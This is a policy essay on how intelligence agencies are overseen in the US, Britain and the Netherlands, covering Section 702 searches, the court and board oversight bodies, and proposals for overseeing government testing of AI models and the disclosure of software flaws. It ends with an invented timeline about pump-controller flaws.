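The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways to supervise officials in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems by inspecting a sample of an agency's work through hearings, audits and visits. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens, companies and pressure groups the right to see decisions, object and sue, and step in when somebody complains. McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators were sensible to prefer fire alarms,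 which take little of their time and bring them problems that voters care about, so a Congress that held few hearings might still be supervising well.

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and 20 of them are unlawful. An overseer who inspects 2 per cent of the decisions has a one-in-three chance of finding at least one of the 20. If each unlawful decision has a victim, and one victim in ten complains, there is an 88 per cent chance of at least one complaint. But if the decisions are secret and only one victim in a thousand finds out and complains, the chance falls to 2 per cent.

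Secrecy therefore removes the form of oversight that takes less effort and usually works better. People under surveillance don't know about it, companies that hand over their messages are generally forbidden to tell them, and an employee who tells a journalist could go to prison. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates that American agencies had 349,823 foreign targets in 2025 under a single surveillance law, Section 702. That year the government notified defendants in only six criminal proceedings that it intended to use information from certain kinds of intelligence surveillance against them.

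The government did tell one defendant, Agron Hasbajrami, about the surveillance, but only after he had pleaded guilty to a terrorism charge. The FBI had arrested him at a New York airport in 2011. More than a decade after his arrest, a federal judge held that officials need a warrant to search Section 702 data for an American's communications, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* explains. Other courts do not have to follow that ruling.

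Even an overseer who knows about a problem may be unable to tell the public. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked James Clapper at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew that the NSA was collecting records of nearly everybody's phone calls, but he could not lawfully say so. The public learned about it three months later from Edward Snowden.

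### What each overseer can see and stop

The main American oversight bodies grew out of an earlier leak. In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had been spying on Americans at home. A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated and found that the CIA had opened more than 200,000 letters and that telegraph companies had been handing over copies of international telegrams for thirty years. Both chambers then set up permanent intelligence committees, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created the surveillance court.

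| Body | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence committees | Budgets, briefings and reports, including on covert action | Funding and new laws, but it cannot veto an operation |
| US surveillance court | The government's applications and its reports of breaches | Surveillance that needs the court's approval |
| US inspectors general | Their own agency's files and staff | Nothing directly; they report to the agency and Congress |
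| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Counterterrorism programmes, including classified ones | Nothing; it advises and publishes |
| British judicial commissioners | Warrant applications that a minister has already approved | The warrant |
| British parliamentary committee | Policy, spending and some past operations | Nothing; it reports to Parliament |
| British tribunal | What an agency holds on a person who complains | It can cancel warrants, order deletion and award damages |
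| Dutch review board | Ministers' permissions to use intrusive powers | The permission |

The surveillance court rejected only about a dozen of some 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, which makes it look weak. Walton replied that this figure leaves out applications that the government changes or withdraws after the court objects. In one three-month period in 2013, the court required substantial changes to 24 per cent of applications. This review constrains what the government asks to do but does not test whether its facts are right.

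Inspectors general can check an agency's facts. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general examined 29 FBI applications to put Americans under surveillance. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four of them, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements. The department later judged very few of the errors important, but the court reviewing the applications had not been in a position to notice them.

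The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can only persuade, but it has sometimes done that well. After Snowden's disclosures, it examined the bulk collection of phone records and reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the collection the following year. Because the board had access to classified files, supporters of the programme could not easily dismiss its findings as uninformed.

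### The committees' complaints

The president must inform the congressional committees of covert action, but in exceptional cases may tell only eight senior members, who usually can't discuss it with their staff. Administrations have restricted briefings on secret surveillance programmes in the same way. After a briefing in July 2003 on the NSA's wiretapping without warrants, Senator Jay Rockefeller sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He could do little more than lock a copy of the letter in a safe.

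Access can be a problem even when a committee has staff. From 2009, Senate investigators read more than six million pages about the CIA's secret detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. They had to use computers provided by the CIA, and hundreds of documents disappeared from them. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly accessed the investigators' files. The Senate committee published a long summary that December and accused the CIA of misleading Congress and the White House. A determined committee can find out a great deal, but this investigation took over five years and the CIA had already ended the programme.

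Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, has studied why such determination is rare. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011) she blames Congress more than the agencies. Few voters or pressure groups reward a member for mastering satellites and codes. The House has long limited most members to eight years on its intelligence committee, so many leave at about the time they have learned the subject. The intelligence committees only authorise spending, while other committees decide how much money the agencies get, so an agency can seek friendlier treatment from those committees.

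In a 2006 study, Zegart tracked 340 recommendations for intelligence reform that commissions and other official studies had made in the decade before September 2001. The government had fully carried out 35 and taken no action on 268. Some of the recommendations were probably bad, and many had nothing to do with oversight. But such a low rate suggests that Congress seldom forced an agency to change unless there was a scandal or an attack.

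British members of parliament have similar complaints. The Intelligence and Security Committee ended an inquiry into the treatment of detainees in 2018 because the government would not let it question officers on acceptable terms. It sent the prime minister a report on Russia in 2019, but the report was not published until nine months later. In 2023 the committee complained that no prime minister had met it since December 2014. It also objected that the Cabinet Office controlled the committee's staff, since the committee is supposed to oversee part of that department.

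### Judges who decide in advance

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the most intrusive warrants need approval from a minister and then from a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. In urgent cases the agency can start before the judge decides, but the judge must decide within three working days. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads these judges and, unlike the American surveillance court, has inspectors who visit the agencies.

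The arrangement still depends on the agencies being candid. In 2019 MI5 told the commissioner that it had not been controlling intercepted data properly in one of its computer systems. Some of its staff had known about the problem for years. Judges had relied on MI5's assurances about how it handled such data when they approved warrants. The commissioner called MI5's conduct "undoubtedly unlawful", and in 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints from the public, found serious failings going back to 2014.

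Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal is meant to uncover abuses by the intelligence agencies by hearing complaints, which anyone may make without proving that they were under surveillance. It was founded in 2000 but did not rule against the agencies until February 2015, in a case that campaigners could bring only because of what Edward Snowden had leaked.

The Netherlands has given its overseers more power to block intrusive surveillance. Since 2018 a board called the TIB, most of whose members are former judges, has reviewed ministers' permissions for hacking, interception and other intrusive methods. A permission lapses if the board finds it unlawful. The board has rejected only a small share of requests, but these included plans to tap internet cables in bulk, which it thought were not targeted enough.

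The Dutch agencies complained that the board was slowing them down too much against Russian and Chinese hackers. In 2024 a temporary law loosened the rules for investigating such countries. It moved some checks from before an operation to during it, when a separate oversight committee can order the agency to stop, and it let the agencies appeal. Bert Hubert, a technical expert on the board, had resigned over the plan in 2022. The compromise suits hacking, where a target may change servers overnight, but an overseer who steps in partway through an operation cannot undo the copying the agency has already done.

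### Section 702 and the counting of searches

The best public figures on whether oversight changes an agency's behaviour come from Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress added the section in 2008 to let the NSA and other agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those targets, and may search the data using an American's name, phone number or email address. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the government's rules for choosing targets, handling the data and searching it once a year.

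According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), FBI agents abused their access to communications collected under Section 702 by making baseless searches for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. After overseers found these searches, the FBI tightened its rules, and in 2024 Congress made most of the new rules law. An agent must now record a reason for each search and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department audits the searches.

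| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets (estimate) | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Search terms about Americans, FBI | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Search terms about Americans, NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |

The FBI made 119,383 of these searches in 2022, according to the government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, and 94 per cent fewer in 2025. The privacy board found 98.5 per cent compliance with the newest rules, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog. If that rate applied to all the 2025 searches, about 110 of them would have been improper.

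The fall is less certain than it looks because the published counts may be incomplete. In August 2024 Justice Department officials learned that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that let staff pick out Americans' messages without anyone counting, approving or auditing the search. The FBI had not treated this as a separate search. The department told the court and said it had shut the tool down in early 2025. In March 2026 the court reportedly found that the FBI was using a similar tool, and that the NSA and CIA had their own. The Brennan Center concludes that the counts for both years are incomplete. The privacy board described the matter more mildly, as an unclear definition that the government has since settled, and said use of the tool is now recorded.

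Under both accounts, the true number of searches is unknown. The FBI's searches probably did fall a lot, because agents who need a lawyer's approval will run fewer, and half the drop since 2022 came before the 2024 law. But the tenfold fall between 2023 and 2024 may partly reflect agents switching to a tool whose searches nobody counted. When an overseer judges an agency by a number, it matters a lot how the agency defines what to count.

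The DOJ inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) also found improvement. But it covered only about a year, and the inspectors could not conclude that the problems were over, according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025).

The court can also refuse government requests. In February 2025 it rejected a plan to use Section 702 against drug trafficking, because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not explicitly include the stricter legal test for keeping and searching information about Americans. The government rewrote the rules and the court approved the plan 48 days later. This was a small correction to a problem the judges could see in the documents they were given, whereas they could not have found the filtering tools that way.

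### Where American oversight stood in 2026

The March 2026 ruling was still secret in December. The American Prospect (2026) pointed out that the public knows of it mainly because the *New York Times* reported it on 9 April. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish it within 15 days, but Wyden (2026) told colleagues that the administration had refused. He could describe the court's findings only in a classified letter, which senators had to read in a secure room. He did disclose that searches in the category that includes politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI would not explain why. A senator quoted in the Congressional Record said that the administration was appealing against the ruling.

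Congress's strongest power over Section 702 is to let it expire. The law has always had an end date, and Congress has generally changed it when renewing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. In June 2026 the House rejected a temporary extension by 218 votes to 198, and the section lapsed on 12 June. AP (2026) reported that Democrats were protesting against President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with little intelligence experience, as acting Director of National Intelligence. The secret ruling was not the main reason for the lapse.

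The surveillance continued after Section 702 was repealed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders already in force remain valid until they expire, and that companies must still obey them. The court also continues to supervise the surveillance. These orders run until 17 March 2027, after which the government would generally need a separate order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In June two Republican committee chairmen asked for a draft executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

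In November, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, were pushing to renew FISA Section 702 before the newly elected Congress took over (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). More than 25 civil society groups objected to adding the renewal to the annual defence bill, and the question was still unsettled on 18 November (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

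The privacy board has fared worse. In January 2025 Trump fired its three Democratic members, leaving it with one member, two short of a quorum. Two of them sued, and in May Walton, the former head of the surveillance court, ruled in their favour. He wrote that if a president could fire members freely, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). An appeals court suspended his order that summer, then put the case on hold pending the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a similar dispute over the Federal Trade Commission.

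The Supreme Court sided with the president and, according to *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), ended the protection of independent agencies' members against removal. The privacy board's case was apparently still undecided in November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to preserve the board's independence. The fired members' chances look poor, since the law that created the board does not even expressly forbid a president to remove them.

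The board has kept publishing, including the favourable review of the FBI's searches. That review may well be right, but a favourable report is less convincing from a body whose members can lose their jobs for writing an unfavourable one. The same doubt applies to the inspectors general. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

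### What oversight costs

Intelligence officials argue that overseers slow them down and endanger their sources. Nextgov's *DOJ watchdog to review FBI data retrieval uses under contested spying authority* (2025) reports that many of them oppose a warrant rule for searching Americans' data because they think it would delay investigations. The workload would depend heavily on the number of searches. If each application took a lawyer ten hours, the 7,413 FBI search terms counted in 2025 would occupy about 40 lawyers full-time for a year, but the 119,383 counted in 2022 would have needed more than 600. A warrant rule would also prevent many useful searches, because they happen before there is enough evidence for a warrant.

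Some searches are meant to help the person named. For example, the FBI may search a foreign hacker's messages for an American company's address to see whether the company is a victim. The privacy board worried that the new rules had made some agents reluctant to run proper searches. If so, some victims may not have been warned, and counts of violations would not include those missed warnings.

The government also says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily briefing relies on Section 702, according to McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that losing or reducing it would "significantly impair U.S. security", in a statement quoted in *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026), from the Senate Republican Leader's office. This is a good argument for keeping the collection but a much weaker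 one against checks on searches for Americans, because the 60 per cent figure covers the whole programme, and most of that has nothing to do with such searches.

Oversight can endanger sources, because overseers can leak and every extra reader adds some risk, but the danger is easy to exaggerate. When gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, in December 1975, officials suggested that the congressional investigations were partly to blame. The Church Committee had not revealed his name, which a magazine and an Athens newspaper had already printed. Snowden and the thieves who took EternalBlue did far more damage to the NSA's secrets than any known leak from an oversight body.

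### Who checks whether protection lost out

Most of these bodies check whether an agency obeyed the law and respected privacy, usually that of its own citizens. An agency can do both and still leave the public exposed to a danger in order to keep an intelligence advantage. If the NSA were again keeping secret a software flaw as widespread as the one behind EternalBlue, the surveillance court would have no reason to hear of it, because keeping a flaw secret is not surveillance. The privacy board would have little reason to review it either, because the board deals with counterterrorism. An inspector general could check whether staff had followed the equities process, but they could follow it fully and still keep the flaw secret.

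The same gap exists in Section 702. The court has approved collection on terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and foreign governments. The first two are mostly protective, but the third could cover either a germ weapons laboratory or a trade ministry. If the NSA moved a hundred linguists from monitoring the laboratory to monitoring the ministry, it would break none of the rules the court enforces.

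President Biden's 2022 order on signals intelligence goes a little further, since it bans spying to give companies a commercial advantage. In September 2025 the privacy board reported that the agencies had updated their policies to comply with the order. The board reviewed written policies, so it could not establish where intelligence went after it was collected.

Testing AI models before release seems to fall outside the remit of both the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The NSA needs no surveillance order to examine a model that a company volunteers, and the board oversees counterterrorism, which does not in itself include a model's hacking ability. That leaves the inspectors general and the congressional committees to find out whether the agency told software makers about the flaws it found.

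The committees are the only American overseers whose remit clearly covers the whole question. The Senate committee used that remit in 1978 to investigate whether the NSA had weakened the Data Encryption Standard, and published at least a summary of its findings. But committee members often want both tasks done. Himes, who wanted the NSA to have the most capable hacking tools, also helps oversee how it uses them. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner reviews GCHQ's decisions about which flaws to withhold. This is probably the nearest thing to an independent check, though it covers only flaws.

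If American intelligence agencies learn that someone intends to kill, seriously injure or kidnap a person, a 2015 directive requires them to warn that person. A senior officer can waive the duty if a warning would endanger sources or operations, but the agency must record the reason. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, press freedom groups sued to learn whether American agencies had known of a threat to him. In 2021 an appeals court allowed the agencies to refuse even to say whether they had any records. An inspector general could count the waivers and the reasons given for them, but no such figures are public.

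## Proposals to constrain agencies that hold both roles

Few existing overseers ask whether an agency left the public exposed in order to keep an advantage. Reformers have tried to change that since at least 2013. Some want to take one of the two roles away from the agency. Others would let it keep both, but put civilians in charge of the hard decisions, restrict what the agency may do with what it learns, or let outsiders check its work.

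### Splitting or merging the two sides

After Edward Snowden's leaks, President Obama asked five advisers, including a former acting director of the CIA, to review American surveillance. Their report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), recommended limiting the NSA to foreign intelligence and making its Information Assurance Directorate, which protected codes and networks, a separate agency within the Defense Department. The advisers thought the new agency would fit better in the Department of Homeland Security, but they expected Congress to resist moving the money.

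They worried that staff who had found a way into a device would not want anyone to fix the flaw. They also noticed that senior managers can read the intelligence a break-in produces but see little when a defence works, so defenders may lose arguments over money and staff even if nobody means to neglect them. Many outside experts no longer believed that the NSA was committed to defence, which is a serious problem because the agency needs their help.

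Obama did not adopt the split, and in 2016 the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, merged its eavesdropping and defensive directorates. He argued that both sides now studied the same software and needed the same skills. Critics replied that companies would hesitate to report a weakness to people who might exploit it. In October 2019 the agency made defence a separate directorate again. Three months later it publicly took credit for telling Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates. The disclosure shows that an agency with both roles will sometimes reveal a flaw it could have exploited, though one case can't establish that the new structure was the reason.

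Britain also kept both roles in one agency, but it made the defensive side more public and gave it more influence. When GCHQ opened the National Cyber Security Centre in 2016, it chose ordinary London offices that companies could visit without entering a spy agency. According to GCHQ's account of its equities process, the centre's chief executive chairs the committee that settles disputed cases. The chief executive still works for the head of GCHQ. Germany and France give the two roles to separate agencies. The German cyber security office grew out of the foreign intelligence service's cipher branch and became separate in 1991, and the French one answers to the prime minister's staff. Nobody seems to have measured which arrangement leaves fewer flaws unrepaired.

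Splitting an agency can reduce the number of flaws that get repaired, because defenders cannot argue for repairing a flaw they don't know about. Suppose the hackers in a merged agency find 100 flaws and tell the defenders about all of them, and the defenders win the argument for repair 60 times. After a split, independent defenders might win 90 per cent of their arguments, but if the hackers tell them about only half the flaws, only 45 will be repaired. With these invented figures, a split leads to more repairs only if the hackers pass on more than two-thirds of the flaws they find.

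Separating the offensive and defensive roles requires a duty to notify the defenders and a body to enforce it. Separation also makes two agencies compete for the same few experts and slows warnings between them, which is why the NSA's leaders preferred a merger. The case for separation is stronger where an agency depends on outsiders' voluntary cooperation. For example, an AI developer that hands over a model cares a great deal about whether the agency receiving it also does offensive work.

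### Civilians in charge, spies as advisers

A milder reform keeps the agency intact but takes the final decision away from it. The NSA runs the secretariat of the equities process and decides which AI models are dangerously good at hacking, although it has a stake in both. *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2016), by former White House cyber officials Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, proposed moving the secretariat to the Department of Homeland Security. Days after the WannaCry attack in May 2017, members of Congress from both parties introduced the PATCH Act, which would have established the equities board in law and made the Homeland Security secretary its chair. The bill never passed, and the charter that the White House published that November left the secretariat with the NSA.

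A civilian centre would receive AI models, test them and make the decisions, while the intelligence agency would lend it hackers and tell it what foreign attackers are doing. Britain's AI Security Institute already works roughly this way.

An adviser with all the secret evidence can still decide the matter in practice. If the agency tells a civilian director that a model is dangerous, for reasons too secret to share, she can only agree or risk rejecting a warning she cannot check. She would need staff with clearances high enough to read the evidence, and a rule requiring the agency to give its advice in writing. Both cost money, and the American civilian bodies have recently been losing staff and influence.

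Some members of Congress want to combine the two roles further. In June, Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina offered an amendment to the annual defence bill. That amendment, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would give one Pentagon official many duties concerning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human experts in most fields. The official would plan how to limit its spread, look for exploitable weaknesses in rivals' systems, devise strategies to keep the United States ahead, and assess whether the Pentagon should build such an AI itself in a single secure project.

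There is a case for giving one official both roles. The person who best understands what a model can do will be better at both containing and using it, and arguments between departments would not delay decisions in a crisis. But the same official would judge whether a technology was too dangerous to spread and whether to ask for the money to build it. The research provisions in the December text of the defence bill include no section with the amendment's title, although parts of the amendment could have moved elsewhere.

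### Limits on what an agency may do with what it learns

Other proposals would let the agency see the model but restrict how it uses and shares what it learns. A testing agreement could forbid the examiners from using the model, or any flaw it finds, for spying, and from passing one company's methods to another. The ban on spying addresses the failure in Iraq, where American agencies reportedly used access granted for inspections to listen to military messages.

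American law has a partial precedent. A 2015 statute on cyber threats let the government use information that companies shared with it only for listed purposes, and not to regulate their lawful activities. But the list was broad enough that it could cover a good deal of intelligence work, since it included investigating espionage and preventing serious economic harm.

Aviation offers a better example. In 1975 the US aviation regulator began asking pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots feared that it would punish them. The following year it handed the job to NASA, which cannot ground pilots and removes names before passing on the lessons. NASA had no use for the information against pilots, so they did not have to trust a promise. By contrast, almost anything an intelligence agency learns about an AI model could help it spy.

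Reviewers' memories are the hardest thing to control. A hacker who has watched a model break into a telephone network cannot forget the method when she returns to her usual job. An agency could bar her from offensive work for a while, but doing this for every reviewer would soon leave far fewer people for that work. Suppose an agency has 40 people able to examine the best models, and each review occupies ten of them for a month. If those ten must then stay away from offensive work for six months, four reviews a year will take up 280 of the 480 person-months that the 40 could have spent on it.

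Intelligence officials would object, more basically, that it seems perverse to forbid the government to use a test result that reveals a way into a hostile state's germ weapons laboratory. An exception for imminent danger to life would answer this objection, provided the agency had to record each use and tell an overseer. A wider exception for "national security" would permit almost everything the rule forbids.

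To prevent favouritism, the agency can send each warning to every affected company at the same time and publish the conditions for receiving one. But President Trump's June memorandum directs the agencies to work closely with frontier developers, and officials who talk to three companies every week will find it hard to treat a fourth the same way.

### The Senate's intelligence bill

Congress could put some of these limits into law. Each year it considers a bill that authorises the agencies' spending and adjusts their powers. The Senate version is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), or S. 4615. The committee approved it in May by 14 votes to 3, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026).

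S. 4615 had not become law by 8 December 2026. The text of the annual defence bill from that day, the House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has nine divisions, one of which is an intelligence act with the same title as S. 4615. Congress also passed the previous year's intelligence act as part of the annual defence bill, after negotiations between the two chambers' committees, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. Negotiators can drop sections, so this section describes the version of S. 4615 that the Senate committee approved.

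**Section 308** would give the Director of National Intelligence "no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". Congress has restricted the CIA in nearly the same words since 1947. The aim is to stop an official who receives foreign secrets from also using force or legal compulsion against people at home. The committee wrote the section months before President Trump put the director, Jay Clayton, in joint charge of the AI task force. Under section 308, Clayton could not order an AI company to hand over its files, but the task force's other leader runs the Federal Trade Commission, which has subpoena powers. The section would have few drawbacks, but it does nothing about informal pressure, which seems to have mattered more so far.

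Section 701 would set up a three-year trial in which the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center shares intelligence about foreign spying, theft and sabotage with AI companies. The companies could use it only to detect and stop such activity. The NSA could not choose participants in a way that gave one a competitive advantage over another, or exclude a company for its political views. Taking part would not count as government approval of a company's products. The trial's information-sharing arrangements could not set "standards, requirements, or best practices" for developing or deploying AI.

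That last restriction applies only to arrangements made under section 701, so it would not stop the NSA from setting the classified benchmark under Trump's June order, which came two weeks after the bill. The ban on favouritism also has a gap, because a company qualifies only if it already supplies AI or its infrastructure to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. A developer that refuses such work, or is too small to win it, would get none of the warnings. The section restricts what companies may do with the NSA's intelligence but sets no similar limit on what the NSA may do with what they report in return. It also exempts those reports from public disclosure.

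Section 704 would open a subsidised test-bed at the same NSA centre to university and company researchers, who could examine unreleased models there if the developers agreed. The NSA could restrict what the researchers publish only as far as necessary to protect classified information or the developers' commercial secrets. This is the bill's best answer to the complaint that nobody outside government can repeat the government's tests. However, a cautious developer could call almost any embarrassing result a commercial secret, and the NSA would write the terms of use.

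**Section 709** would require the Director of National Intelligence to send the president and the intelligence committees a written assessment of the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed the export of advanced AI chips, the machines that make them or an American model's weights. The same would apply before the United States joined an AI agreement with a foreign government. The assessment would cover whether the buyer might pass the technology to China or Russia or use it for domestic surveillance. It would also cover whether the sale would "reinforce United States artificial intelligence dominance", so the analysts would perform both tasks in one document.

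Requiring the agencies to state the danger before a sale is sensible, especially since Congress would also see the assessment. But the section has no exception for urgent or routine cases. If Commerce granted 250 such licences a year, analysts would have to finish about one assessment every working day, and they would probably copy old ones. Chip makers could also reasonably object to the three-month wait.

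Section 710 would give the director of the NSA 90 days to report whether the equities process can handle weaknesses in AI systems, such as a way to steal a model or get around its safeguards. If the director found that it could not, and that the public interest called for such reviews, the NSA would have 30 more days to create a procedure for them. The director would have to consult the heads of the CIA and the FBI, but not the Commerce Department or any purely defensive agency. The NSA, which might want to keep such weaknesses secret, would therefore decide whether anyone else should review them.

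Section 710 separately covers flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. The NSA would brief the committees on how many there are, and on whether attackers now find the same flaws so quickly that the case for disclosure has changed. That briefing could be very useful, since nobody has published a rediscovery rate for the new tools, but the section does not require the NSA to make any of it public.

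Other parts of the bill would strengthen the agency. Section 501 would let the NSA's director evaluate intelligence and send it directly to Congress, which might help if a Director of National Intelligence were withholding a warning about an American model. However, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), another section would limit "intelligence related to national security" to foreign threats. A domestic threat might not qualify, and the NSA's director would not be required to send Congress anything.

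Section 306 would make it slightly easier for employees to report urgent concerns to the committees. An intelligence officer who wants to do so must first get instructions on how to do it securely. The section would let the officer go ahead if the agency's leaders did not reply within seven days.

The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July. The bill would create a chief AI officer for all the agencies and give their inspector general new powers, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). It would also greatly increase spending on frontier models for intelligence collection and cyber operations, ExecutiveGov reported. Both committees want closer oversight of AI and more use of it, but neither bill includes a rule for what an agency should do when its two roles conflict.

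### Outside experts with access to the secrets

In October 2026, Mingyan Liu suggested two changes to Trump's June order in an article for the Federation of American Scientists. The first would have outside specialists check how the NSA sets and applies its standard for dangerous models. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres to do this. These are non-profit bodies that work mainly for the government, and her examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers because their contracts restrict outside work.

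Liu bases her proposal on FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors check the security of cloud services but officials decide whether to approve them. Government agencies would likewise still make the final decisions about AI models. She accepts that the extra step takes time and money but considers both manageable. Developers who welcomed the order's 30-day limit might disagree if the assessors took ten of those days.

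These centres are independent of the AI companies, but much less so of the NSA. All of Liu's examples work for the Defense Department, which contains the NSA. The NSA itself sponsors one of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. That centre's mathematicians could certainly spot a badly designed test, but they seem less likely to tell their main customer that it had kept a flaw secret for too long. Whoever judges how long the NSA keeps flaws secret should get its money from somewhere else, perhaps directly from Congress.

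Liu also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get a model early. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does, such as running a power grid. A small security company could then see whether it qualified and complain if officials passed it over. This would cost almost nothing, and mainly those who benefit from the present vagueness would have reason to object.

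The Senate committee also wants more outsiders to see secrets, though for a different purpose. Its report on the bill favours faster security clearances, or one-off briefings, for leading AI researchers so that they can recognise foreign spying. But a clearance also obliges its holder to keep what they learn secret. Experts can act as a check on an agency only if they are allowed to publish their conclusions, as the privacy board was when it reported that collecting phone records in bulk had achieved little.

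### Public counts, expiry dates and foreign reviewers

An agency can publish numbers without revealing any secret method. For AI testing, it could state how many models it examined, how many exceeded the threshold, how long it asked developers to wait, and how many flaws it reported to software makers. Because only a handful of companies build such models, readers would soon work out which company was behind an entry such as "one model delayed". Publishing a year late would remove most of that problem.

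A count of the days an agency keeps flaws secret, with the most dangerous flaws listed separately, would show delays that a disclosure rate does not. Suppose two agencies each find 100 flaws and eventually disclose 90, one taking a week over each and the other five years. Both have a disclosure rate of 90 per cent, but the first has kept those 90 flaws secret for a total of 630 days and the second for about 164,000.

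Expiry dates force an agency to ask for its powers again. Section 701's trial would end after three years, and the NSA would have to report to Congress 90 days before that. A similar date on the reported pause in cryptographic research would make officials justify continuing it. But Congress may renew a power without much thought, or let it lapse because of an unrelated quarrel. Supporters of a power can also attach its renewal to the defence bill, since few members will vote down a whole defence budget over one clause. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes such a plan for Section 702.

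National overseers also tend to neglect harm to foreigners, who don't vote for them. International review might help, but governments rarely show their secrets to one another's inspectors. In 2018 the overseers of five European countries, including Belgium and the Netherlands, warned that each could examine only its own agencies' side of a data exchange. Testing AI models together is easier, because testers can share a method without sharing intelligence. In November 2024 American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a joint trial on a Meta model that anyone could already download. Nobody has shown that governments would do the same with a closed model that one of them wanted for spying.

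### An invented case: the pump controllers

Suppose a country has adopted most of these proposals. A developer gives an unreleased model to a civilian testing centre, where hackers on loan from an intelligence agency help to examine it. One of them discovers that the model can write a working attack on a common pump controller after reading only the manual, using two unreported flaws. Thousands of waterworks and a rival navy's fuel depots depend on these controllers.

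| Day | What happens | Who learns of it | Who decides | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The centre receives the model | The centre and the agency's hackers | The developer, which could have refused | Nothing |
| 4–5 | The hacker logs the attack, and the centre notifies the equities board's civilian secretariat | The developer and the secretariat | Nobody, as notification is compulsory | Nothing |
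| 6–9 | Outside assessors repeat the test | The assessors | The assessors judge whether the result is right | Nothing |
| 10–12 | The agency asks to keep one flaw for a year | The board | The board, by vote | Nothing |
| 13 | The centre reports both flaws | The controller's maker and the legislature's intelligence committee | The board has already decided | Nothing |
| 30 | Early access begins | Partners who meet the published criteria | The developer and the centre | Nothing |
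| 58 | The maker issues a repair | Everyone | The maker | Both flaws and how to fix them |
| 75 | The developer releases the model | Everyone | The developer | A summary of the tests and the danger they found |
| A year later | The centre publishes its figures | Everyone | The law requires it | One model over the threshold, and two flaws reported within nine days |

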